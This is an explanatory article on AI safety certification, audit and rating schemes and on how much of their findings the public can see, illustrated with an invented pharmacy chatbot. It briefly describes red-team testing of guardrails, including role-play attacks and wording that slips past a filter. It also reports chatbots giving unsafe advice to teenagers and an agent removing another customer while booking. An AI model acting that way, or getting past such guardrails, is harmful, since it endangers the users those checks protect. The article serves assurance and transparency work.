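# Public disclosure of AI safety certification results and its effects on trust

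## What is an AI safety certificate, and which of its results can be made public?

An AI safety certificate is a formal statement by an independent organisation that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated standard. Certification bodies, which assess applicants and issue or refuse certificates, have long certified companies' food safety, information security and energy management, and now offer certificates for AI as well. The certificate is a short document based on a much larger body of evidence (test results, interviews, internal records, a list of faults) that hardly anyone outside the company and the certification body reads. How much of that evidence is made public affects whether the certificate gives anyone a good reason to trust the AI.

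### Certification and the words around it

Most of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by the two organisations that jointly write worldwide technical standards. It defines certification as a third party's statement that something fulfils specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. When a provider makes the same kind of statement about its own product, it is called a "declaration". Checks by an outside consultant do not count as third-party if the company being checked controls the consultant's work. A system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, is therefore first-party material, however candid it is.

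An audit is a structured examination of evidence against criteria that the parties fix beforehand. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. Sending a thousand dangerous questions to a chatbot and counting the refusals is an evaluation. The evaluation becomes part of an audit if an auditor compares the count with a required minimum. Certification happens only when a certification body decides, based on the results, to issue its statement, and many audits end without one. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (NTIA, 2024), guidance from a US government agency, treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for any certification.

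An accreditation body checks that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent. This check is voluntary in most countries, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, the accreditation bodies' former international association. A company can therefore hold a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has checked.

A trust label is a short public mark or grade that shows non-experts the result of an assessment, and it is the part of certification that ordinary people are most likely to see. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, describes such a mark or label as the typical form of certification. Neither the label nor the certificate is a warranty. As ISO/IEC point out, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

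### The life of a certificate

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is the easiest to follow from start to finish. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for "AI management systems", the policies, responsibilities and checks through which an organisation governs its AI. Certification bodies follow the general rules for certifying management systems, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and since July 2025 an AI supplement, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist India's accreditation board uses to vet certifiers, reproduces clauses from both documents.

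The company first submits an application stating the scope it wants, which processes it outsources and whether a consultant helped it prepare. The certification body can decline the application, but must then record its reasons and explain them to the company. The confidentiality rules keep the refusal between the company and the certification body.

Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the company will withhold anything from the auditors, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their job without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access. In stage 1, the auditors read the documentation and judge whether the company is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff, observe processes and check records to see whether the company follows its own policies. They examine only samples and must state this in a disclaimer in their report.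 They therefore know less than the company does, though more than any other outsider.

The company receives a written audit report that lists each fault, called a "nonconformity", with the requirement it breaches. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to certify the company. Before certifying it, they must verify that any major faults have been corrected, but for minor faults they need only accept the company's plan to correct them. A company can therefore receive a valid certificate while it still has known minor faults, and the rules do not require the certificate to mention them. The certificate must state the company's name and location, the standard, the scope, the dates of issue and expiry, an identification code, the certification body's name, and the version of the internal document that defines the scope.

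A certificate normally runs for three years. The certification body does a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a full recertification audit in the third. Between audits, the company must report changes that could affect its conformity. The NABCB checklist gives changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and the management system as examples, but does not list the release of a new AI model. If the company seriously or persistently fails to meet the certification requirements, or does not allow audits, the certification body suspends the certificate. A suspension rarely lasts more than six months, after which the certification body restores the certificate, narrows its scope or withdraws it. If the certificate is withdrawn, the company must stop advertising it.

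Under these rules, the public can see little of this. A certification body must publish its general procedures, including how it grants and withdraws certificates. On request, it must confirm whether a particular certificate is valid, who holds it, and which standard and scope it covers. Nearly everything else about the client stays confidential unless the client releases it or consents to its release. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, reads the rules more strictly. According to its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, a certification body may not make audit reports, or even certificates, generally accessible without the client's consent, and a person who asks about a certificate needs a legitimate interest in the answer. DAkkS also places ISO/IEC 42001 among the "particularly sensitive" programmes.

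Bad news is easier to find about certifiers than about their clients. The US accreditation body ANAB lists the certification bodies it has suspended or removed, and it also publishes a record of abandoned applications for accreditation. That record shows that DNV Business Assurance USA applied for ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in February 2024 and withdrew in November, with "Voluntary" as the only reason given. Under the rules above, an AI company that abandons its application for a certificate leaves no comparable public record.

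### Certifying a process, a model or a deployed system

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot called Dosewell, which answers customers' questions about medicines. (Dosewell and all the figures below are invented.) Dosewell has three guardrails, which are measures that keep an AI system from harmful or forbidden behaviour. Its language model is trained to refuse requests for dangerous doses, a filter checks each answer before the customer sees it, and the chatbot has no permission to order prescription drugs. The chain could seek a certificate for its management process, the model or the deployed chatbot, and a customer would learn something different from each.

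A certificate for the management process shows the customer that the chain assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks and acts on complaints, but not whether Dosewell ever recommends a lethal dose. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which describes a method for adding technical safety findings to management audits, states that the ISO/IEC 42001 standard on its own does not certify the safety or security of a deployed AI system that controls machinery. According to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a management certificate does not amount to compliance with the European AI Act either, because it does not cover individual systems. The working group at the Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that management certificates are often mistaken for product certificates. The certification rules forbid companies to put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging.

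A certificate for the model would apply to one version of Dosewell's language model, tested by itself. The customer might learn that version 3.1 refuses nearly all direct requests for dangerous doses. But the pharmacy chain has since added its own instructions, a database of leaflets and a connection to the shop's stock system, and the tests covered none of these. Brundage and colleagues note that a model which refuses harmful requests in a plain chat may still enable harm inside a larger system that chains many actions together, and that strong controls outside a worrying model can keep the risk low.

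The third certificate would cover the deployed chatbot, meaning the model together with its instructions, filter and permissions, as customers use it. This comes closest to what a customer wants to know, but it goes out of date fastest. Brundage and colleagues call the problem configuration drift. Even if the model stays the same, an engineer may relax a filter or switch on a new tool, making an accurate finding misleading, possibly within days. They propose a certificate that names the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the system. If any of these changes materially, the certificate would lose its standing pending review, which is more precise than relying on an annual visit.

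They also argue against relying on an assessment of a single system. A company may have a riskier internal tool, alongside its safest public product, that no auditor has examined. The customer would learn nothing from a clean Dosewell certificate about the chain's other AI systems, and little about whether its staff would notice the next fault, which the management certificate is at least meant to address.

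### Levels of disclosure

Suppose the pharmacy chain obtains the certificate for the deployed chatbot. The certification body sends Dosewell 2,000 requests for dangerous dosing advice, 1,600 in English and 400 in Spanish. The standard allows harmful answers to at most 5% of them. Dosewell answers 60 harmfully, or 3%, and passes. The auditors also find that staff do not log the times when the filter is down, which counts as a minor fault, and they accept a plan to fix it. This was the chain's second attempt, after its first was refused in March.

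The table shows the same audit at six levels of disclosure. Each row adds to the rows above it.

| Level | What the public can read | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Dosewell holds a safety certificate. | What the certificate covers, and whether it is current |
| Scope and dates | It covers dosing advice by text in English and Spanish, on model version 3.1, from 10 June 2026 to 9 June 2027. | How well Dosewell did |
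| Grade | B, on a scale from A to D. | Why Dosewell missed an A |
| Summary of findings | Harmful answers to 3% of 2,000 dangerous requests, against a limit of 5%; one minor fault still open. | Where the failures occurred |
| Full report | Harmful answers to 15 of 1,600 requests in English and 45 of 400 in Spanish; the test method; the missing filter logs. | The refusal in March |
| Refusals, failures and withdrawals | In March the certification body refused a certificate after 240 harmful answers to 2,000 requests. | Problems that no auditor looked for |

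A Spanish-speaking customer who reads the summary would expect about three harmful answers per hundred dangerous requests. The full report gives a rate of eleven per hundred in Spanish and about one in English. The summary is accurate, but its average hides the higher rate for Spanish speakers, the group that most needs the warning.

Publishing refusals concerns every applicant, while publishing more of a report concerns only the successful ones. Even if a scheme put each full report online, readers could not tell whether a company without a certificate had never applied or had applied and failed, or whether a certified company had passed on its first try or its fifth. Withdrawals matter for a similar reason. Someone who saved a copy of a certificate in June would not know in September that it had been withdrawn unless the certification body announced it or the reader asked.

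Full publication could also help people get around a system's safeguards. A complete report on Dosewell, for example, might include the wording that got past its filter. Brundage and colleagues would give different readers different amounts of detail. The company's board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators would receive everything, while other employees and government bodies would receive a lightly redacted version. The public would receive a standardised summary of the scope, the conclusions and the level of assurance, which indicates how much the auditors verified for themselves and how much they took on the company's word. If the company wrote this summary, the auditor would attest that it was fair. The summary corresponds roughly to the fourth row of the table. Particular schemes and laws set different limits on what is made public.

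### Trust and trustworthiness

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of what happens when lay users learn of a model's limits, distinguishes a person's trust from a system's trustworthiness. Trust is a willingness to depend on a system despite the risk. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) uses a definition from the automation researchers Lee and See, who describe trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that trust, which depends on the task. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness* (2025) gives the example of a nuclear non-proliferation analyst, who needs something quite different from an AI system than a curious student does. Similarly, Dosewell may deserve full trust about opening hours but much less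 about doses in Spanish.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with actual trustworthiness, so it can be high in one case and low in another. An English-speaking customer who mostly accepts Dosewell's answers and a Spanish-speaking one who checks each dose with the pharmacist could both be well calibrated. A logo on the screen gives both customers the same information, so it cannot lead them to behave differently. For that, they would need the results broken down by language, or at least a warning based on that breakdown.

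In the research that *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reviews, warranted trust must also be caused by the system's trustworthiness. A customer who trusts Dosewell because of its friendly tone may be right, but only by luck. A certificate can connect trust to trustworthiness, but only if a worse chatbot would have failed to get one. If the certification body passes every applicant, a customer who trusts a safe chatbot because of its certificate is also right only by luck.

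Reliance is how people act on the AI's advice, such as whether they follow it, skip the check with the pharmacist, or ignore the chatbot altogether. Relying on a system more than its quality warrants is over-reliance, and relying on it less than its quality warrants is under-reliance. Researchers often measure trust and reliance in the same way, by counting how often people follow the AI's advice. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, the usual test of whether trust is appropriate is to make the system more or less trustworthy and see how much people then rely on it. Researchers also commonly use questionnaires, but people's answers may not match their behaviour. For example, a customer can say they distrust Dosewell and still take the dose it suggested.

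## What do current certification schemes show the public?

Several organisations now certify, register or rate AI systems and the companies behind them. In nearly every scheme, the public can confirm that a certificate or rating exists, but what else they can read varies widely. Some organisations publish a verdict on a named product. Others publish the test method without the scores, or let the company decide who sees the results. Most of these schemes are voluntary, whereas many kinds of products legally need CE marking to be sold in the European Union.

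### ISO/IEC 42001 and Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body in January 2025. Companies pay for their own audits under this standard, as they do for other management-system certificates. Anthropic posted the certificate on its Trust Center, a website for its compliance documents, along with an overview of the standard. On a help page, Anthropic tells business customers to request copies of compliance documents through its Trust Portal.

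Like any management certificate, Anthropic's contains no measurement of how its product, Claude, behaves. Any minor faults the auditors found are in the audit report, which companies normally keep private.

A member of the public might instead look Anthropic up in a registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body for cloud and AI security. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) contains a general description of ISO/IEC 42001 and the date 21 October 2025, but no findings. The date is when the entry was added, about nine months after the certificate was issued. A reader who mistook it for the start of the certificate's usual three-year term would expect the certificate to expire in October 2028, but it probably expires around January 2028.

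IAF CertSearch, an international database of accredited certificates, is a better place to check a certificate's current status. It marks each certificate as active, suspended, withdrawn, expired or invalid, so the public can see some problems, but it has no category for companies that applied and failed. A missing entry also proves little because, according to guidance from the German accreditation body, not all certification bodies have to use the database.

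A careful reader can also check whether the certifier is accredited, though accreditation does not reveal what the auditors found. UKAS, the British accreditation body, gave its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to the certification company BSI after a pilot. The Singapore Accreditation Council assesses certifiers against the general rules for management-system audits and the AI supplement to them, according to its *Launch of ISO IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*.

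Companies can disclose more than the certification rules require, and some do when the results are good. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, had produced no findings. It also named the four services its certificate covers, including Amazon Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' AI models. But a company whose auditors had found several faults could have displayed the same kind of certificate without disclosing them.

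### SOC 2 and SOC 3: one examination, two audiences

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) divides information between customers and the public more formally. In a SOC 2 examination, a company pays an accounting firm to check how the company protects other people's data. A Type I report covers the design of the protections on a single date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Accountants call the result an attestation rather than a certificate, although companies, including Anthropic, often list it among their certifications.

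Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers security measures from 1 April to 1 October 2025. It contains a statement by the company's management, the auditor's report, a description of the system, and tables of the tests. In such tables, the auditor lists each measure, how they tested it and what they found, including any failures. The report is dated 10 December, so its newest evidence was ten weeks old when it came out.

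A SOC 2 report is meant for a restricted group, mainly customers, business partners and regulators who know the service well enough to interpret the details. Companies often ask readers to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Even so, Automation Consultants has its own report on its website. A SOC 3 report is based on the same kind of examination but is written for anyone. It gives the auditor's overall opinion, management's statement and a shorter description of the system, and leaves out the individual tests and their results.

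An auditor might find that 2 of 25 former employees could still log in a week after leaving, but give a favourable opinion because other measures made up for the lapse. A customer with the SOC 2 report could see the lapse and ask about it, but the public SOC 3 report would show only the favourable opinion.

If a certification body split its findings on Dosewell, the invented pharmacy chatbot, in the same way, the public, including Spanish-speaking customers, would learn only that it had passed. A public version would need to include at least the results that affect how people should use the product, but SOC 3 has no such requirement for AI.

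Neither report tests AI guardrails. The security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover the risks particular to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. However, the AICPA limits stale claims by allowing a company to display the SOC logo for only twelve months after the date of its report.

### The STAR registry

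Anyone can consult the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry for free. Its AI programme evaluates companies against the AI Controls Matrix, a list of security and governance measures for AI services. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels of assurance. At Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about how it applies the measures, and no outside auditor checks the answers. Level 2 also requires an independent assessment.

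In an intermediate step called "Valid-AI-ted", software scores the questionnaire and the company earns a badge. The scoring relies on a large language model, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025), which covered the tool's launch for cloud services. A language model can detect a vague or incomplete answer, but it cannot check whether an answer is true, such as whether staff review logs as the company claims. Someone who sees the badge could easily overestimate how much checking took place.

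Level 2 now accepts more types of audit than it did at its introduction. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* describes the original version of November 2025, which required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A company can now qualify with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which concerns information security in general, as long as the audit extends to the AI Controls Matrix. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026), the submission guide released in October, accepts either certificate or both. Companies can also qualify through SOC 2, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* pairs every route with a questionnaire that has passed the automated scoring. Two companies with the same Level 2 badge may therefore have been through quite different audits, depending on the route they took.

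A company may also be listed in the registry without holding either level. When the Cloud Security Alliance launched the AI programme, it named Anthropic, Sierra and Zendesk as early leaders because they had posted their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates there. Zendesk was the first to add the questionnaire. Anthropic's entry shows the ISO certificate under "Partner Entries" and no STAR for AI level.

The registry lists a company once it has submitted its material and met the requirements. It does not show failures, which would help buyers compare companies. A company that scores badly on the questionnaire has no badge, just like a company that never completed it.

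### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes much closer to testing what an AI system does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. The standard has more than 50 requirements, which cover, for example, whether outsiders can trick an agent with hidden instructions and whether the agent takes actions that nobody authorised.

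The vendor seeking certification first chooses which agents to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that vendors with several agents typically begin with the riskiest, and that the process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff help find gaps at the start and carry out the technical tests, while an auditor chosen by the vendor collects the evidence and writes the report. AIUC then issues the certificate. It repeats the technical tests every quarter, and a full audit follows each year.

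The vendor addresses failures before the auditor completes the final report, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a certified vendor. Testers look for false statements, unsafe use of tools and weaknesses to attack, and the vendor then mitigates what they find. This improves the product, but an agent that needed three rounds of repairs can receive the same certificate as one that needed none.

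The vendor receives the certificate, a detailed audit report with the test results, and a badge for its website or sales material. The public usually sees the badge. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification*, for example, directs readers to the company's Trust Center for the documents. Since June 2026, companies already in the STAR registry have been able to add an AIUC-1 mark to their listings (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), which lets people check the claim without relying on the vendor's website. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, a maker of customer service agents, is one such entry. It explains that AIUC-1 applies to a specific AI system or product and involves quarterly red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would.

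AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor has considerable freedom in deciding what to submit, including which tools and data the agent can use during the audit. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, model versions and tools the auditor covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer with some bargaining power can probably get this information, but someone chatting with the agent on a shop's website has little chance of getting it.

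Even in this scheme, Zeltser notes, documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the sections on safety and society, which call for more judgement than a test of whether an attack succeeds. A reader therefore cannot assume that a tester tried to break every guardrail the standard mentions.

A more serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the related insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused damage. That incentive is real, but it is limited to losses the insurance pays for. AIUC loses nothing, for example, if an agent gives poor advice and the victim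 never makes a claim.

Well-known organizations associated with AIUC-1 may also mislead readers about who oversees it. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers adversarial testing with an audit. BSI also holds the British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation does not cover AIUC-1, whose auditors answer to AIUC. The Cloud Security Alliance displays the AIUC-1 mark in its registry and helped develop the standard, according to Schellman, the first auditor AIUC accredited.

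### MLCommons' planned risk label

MLCommons, an association that develops shared tests for AI, wants to give non-specialists a result they can compare across models. When it announced its AILuminate Global Assurance Program, it argued that ISO/IEC 42001 sets governance requirements but does not specify the measurements that would show whether a model's risks are acceptable. The programme is meant to supply those measurements. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm support it, and two of them develop models that could receive a label.

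Under MLCommons' plan, developers would run their models through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. The questions would stay private so that developers could not train their models to answer them. MLCommons plans to offer practice tests during a model's development and an official test that produces a verified result, which it wants to turn into a "risk label" that a purchasing manager could understand.

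This would tell the public more than a certificate's existence does. If two chatbots had different labels, a buyer would know which had done better on the same test. But the label would be an average, so a good overall grade could hide Dosewell's poor results in Spanish. MLCommons also plans benchmarks for particular languages and regions, which would help if the label showed those results separately.

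The announcement does not specify whether a developer could keep a bad official result private. If so, labels would appear mainly on models that had done well. Practice tests let developers find and fix weaknesses before release, but the public would not see how many attempts that took.

### Singapore's published methods and private scores

Singapore has several connected programmes that disclose different things. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, runs them with its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The oldest is a framework that companies can use to examine their own AI. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* describes the current version, which has 106 process checks under 11 principles, such as safety, fairness and accountability.

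AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that companies using AI Verify could assess themselves or bring in someone independent, and that there was no pass or fail. An AI Verify report is therefore not a certificate, though the name could suggest one. One of the transparency checks is whether the company has a policy on what to tell consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document itself. A company could satisfy this check while its chatbot misleads customers every day, although the foundation offers separate tools for technical tests. After completing the checks, the company can generate a summary report and decide whom to show it to.

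Since July 2025, the two organisations have also run a programme in which independent specialists test AI applications that companies use or plan to use. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One of the applications was a chatbot that junior hospital doctors can ask about treatment and doses. The tests take up to three months and lead to a published case study but not regulatory approval, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

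Participants must publish which risks they considered, how the specialists tested for them and what difficulties they met. They do not have to publish the results, which stay with the company and the tester. Even IMDA receives them only if one of the two asks to share them and IMDA agrees, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025). IMDA charges nothing for its help, but the tester may charge the company, and IMDA has been working on a partial subsidy for those fees.

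The case study *Chatbot for Children and Youths* shows how much can be made public under these rules. MangaChat, a Singaporean company, has a chatbot that talks to children, mostly aged 7 to 17, about their emotions. The chatbot's guardrails are instructions that restrict unsafe answers, rules for refusing inappropriate requests, and a procedure for directing a child in distress towards help. The testing firm AIDX tried to get past these guardrails without access to the chatbot's inner workings.

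AIDX used 1,070 benchmark prompts, including attempts to extract private information, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. It also turned realistic messages into attacks, such as by asking the chatbot to play a role. It tested consistency by expressing suicidal thoughts in different ways and comparing the chatbot's replies. A language model scored most of the answers, and people reviewed its scores because the model was less reliable on emotionally subtle conversations. The work took about 20 days, and AIDX spent half of that time learning about the chatbot and the relevant regulations.

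A specialist can learn a lot from the case study, and another company could copy its method. A parent learns that someone competent looked for the right dangers, but not whether the chatbot ever encouraged self-harm during the tests, because the case study contains no scores. By the disclosure levels used for Dosewell, MangaChat has published part of the full report but not the grade.

Singapore's newest programme accredits firms that test AI systems. On 14 October 2026, the AI Verify Foundation accredited the first five: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that applicants undergo technical, operational and financial evaluations. The accreditation lasts one year and covers only particular kinds of testing, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient*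 (2026). Applying is free, so the foundation earns no fee from approving a weak firm.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states clearly that accreditation does not guarantee that the AI systems a firm tests are safe, and that an assessment does not cover later changes to a system. As with the other schemes, the public list includes only successful applicants. In May the foundation named six organisations that had shown interest, and five of them were in the first group to be accredited. Outsiders cannot tell whether the sixth, Asenion, chose not to apply, is still waiting or failed.

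IMDA also released a guide to testing AI agents on the same day. Under the guide, testers examine which tools an agent used, what information it saw and whether it kept to its permissions, as well as whether it reached the right result. IMDA's chief executive gave the example of an agent that removed another customer from the waiting list while booking a gym class. A tester who checked only for the booking would have marked this as a success. The guide could improve the testing, but the results would still be private.

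### Common Sense Media and ratings without an applicant

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews films, games and apps for families, publishes its ratings even when they are poor. It chooses the AI products that children use most and tests them itself, so a developer cannot avoid a poor rating by not applying. Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* compares the approach to crash tests, in which independent testers rate cars for safety. The ratings are based on using the products, unlike indexes that grade companies from their public documents.

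Common Sense Media's testers pretend to be children or teenagers, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. They ask about subjects that young people raise and continue some conversations over several messages, since a chatbot that handles one worrying remark well may do worse as the conversation goes on. They also use established industry benchmarks. The published assessments describe a product's strengths and risks, and Common Sense Media intends them for parents and teachers as much as for lawmakers and developers.

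The results can be blunt. Common Sense Media headlined one review "Grok AI Chatbot Not Safe for Teens" and found in another that the major AI chatbots are unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. In its latest assessment, it concludes that some AI mental health apps actively harm teenagers. Anyone can look up a product on the *AI Risk Assessments* page and read the verdict without asking the developer.

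A tester working without the developer's cooperation can see that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but is less likely to discover why, or whether the developer already knew. An AIUC-1 auditor can read internal documents that a Common Sense Media tester never sees. A rating can also go out of date as quickly as a certificate for a deployed chatbot. Even so, a parent deciding whether to allow a particular chatbot will probably find these ratings more useful than any certificate described above.

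### Where the schemes stand

AIUC-1, Singapore's programme of independent tests and Common Sense Media's ratings test guardrails most directly. MLCommons' benchmarks would test a model's own refusals, but not necessarily the filters and permissions a company puts around it. ISO/IEC 42001 and AI Verify's process checks mainly establish that a company has suitable procedures. STAR for AI adds more specific security measures, which an outsider assesses only at Level 2. SOC auditors test security measures that may have nothing to do with an AI's answers.

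The table places each scheme on the levels of disclosure from the Dosewell example, according to what a stranger can normally read.

| Scheme | What a stranger can read | Level of disclosure | Do failures appear? | Direct test of guardrails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certificate, if the company posts it, and its status in some cases | Scope and dates | Some suspensions and withdrawals, but no refusals | No |
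| SOC 2 | Usually nothing; selected readers get the test results | Full report, for selected readers only | Yes, for selected readers | No |
| SOC 3 | The auditor's opinion and a short description of the system | Scope and dates | Only if they affect the overall opinion | No |
| STAR for AI | A listing, any badge and the company's account of its measures | Existence, plus the company's own account | No | No |
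| AIUC-1 | A badge or a mark in the STAR registry | Existence | No | Yes, though documents satisfy some requirements |
| AILuminate risk label (planned) | A label that summarises benchmark results | Grade | Undecided | Partly: the model's own refusals |
| AI Verify framework | Whatever the company chooses to share | None required | No; it has no pass or fail | Mostly no; technical tests are separate |
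| Singapore's independent tests | A case study with the risks and methods | Scope, plus the test method without results | No | Yes |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | The names of accredited testing firms | Existence | No | No; it assesses the testers |
| Common Sense Media ratings | A verdict with the product's strengths and risks | Summary of findings | Yes | Yes |

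## What must be published, and what may be withheld?

Under these voluntary schemes, companies and certification bodies mostly decide what the public sees. Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for AI audits, and these rules differ on what must be published. California requires auditors to disclose who they are and how they work, but it does not require anyone to publish an audit's results. Illinois requires the largest AI developers to publish a summary. The European Union will list high-risk AI systems in a public database, but the detailed test records will stay with the company and the authorities.

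### SB 813 and California's approved auditors

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law lets the state designate AI auditors as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. Designation resembles accreditation more than certification, because the state vets auditors rather than AI systems.

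The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs, the application requirements and the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee must not depend on the result. This rule only partly settles whether paid assessors are independent. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author. Companies will probably have to wait longer before they can hire an IVO.

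No company has to hire an IVO, so a developer can release an AI system in California without any audit under this law. If a developer does commission an assessment, neither it nor the IVO has to publish the results. The agency must publish its requirements and criteria, but the law does not require a list of IVOs or of the systems they have assessed. If the pharmacy chain hired an IVO to test Dosewell and learned that the chatbot often gave harmful answers in Spanish, it could keep the report to itself.

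Each IVO must send an annual report to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency takes all the time it is allowed, the first reports will arrive in 2029. Each report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods, any changes to the information in its application, and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. An IVO that had always earned most of its income from one developer would have no change to report. The report need not mention any particular AI system.

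An IVO may redact the report where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In any published version, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and it must keep the unredacted information for five years. For example, it might note that it cut two pages on attack methods for cybersecurity reasons, which is better than cutting them without notice.

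The rule's weakness is that it applies to the documents an IVO sends to the state, so the agency and the Legislature may receive only the redacted versions. The law does not expressly entitle the agency to see the originals, and it appoints no one to judge whether a redaction was necessary. The agency still has some leverage, because its suspension procedures must take account of material misrepresentations in an IVO's required disclosures.

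The agency must also state prominently on its website that the published criteria are not a state recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model. Few customers will visit that website. If the pharmacy chain advertised that a California-designated organisation had assessed Dosewell, many people would probably assume the state had approved it, and SB 813 does not require the company to repeat the disclaimer.

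When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose a customer follows Dosewell's advice and takes a dangerous dose. The pharmacy chain could cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful, but the audit alone would not win the case. The customer also would not win just by showing that the chain had failed to meet one of the standards.

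The provision refers only to whether an audit took place, not to its outcome. The customer's lawyers would want the outcome and could probably demand the report as evidence. A lawsuit may therefore be one of the few ways an unpublished finding becomes public, although courts often let companies keep such documents under seal.

### AB 1405 and the confidentiality rule it lost

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. It concerns "covered AI audits", which examine the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of the safeguards California requires for a chatbot would count. A test of how often Dosewell gives bad dosing advice would probably count only if state law required the pharmacy chain to control that risk.

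California's Government Operations Agency must set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a covered audit without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry will show each auditor's name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, its accreditations, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure, minus any trade secrets. The registry must carry a disclaimer that the state does not endorse the auditor. People will be able to report misconduct by an auditor through the same website. The agency must keep those reports and share them with other agencies where enforcement requires it, but it does not have to publish them.

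The operating procedure will be less informative than the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, first intended. Earlier versions required enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the auditor followed accepted standards. The enacted version requires the auditor to cite the standards it applies and describe the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. An auditor could satisfy this by naming a well-known standard, without telling readers how many questions it puts to a chatbot or how it scores the answers.

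The audit report goes to the audited company. It must cover the scope, the results and the evidence for them, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The public would need this information to know how far to trust the audit, but the law does not require the company to share it. The auditor must keep the records for ten years.

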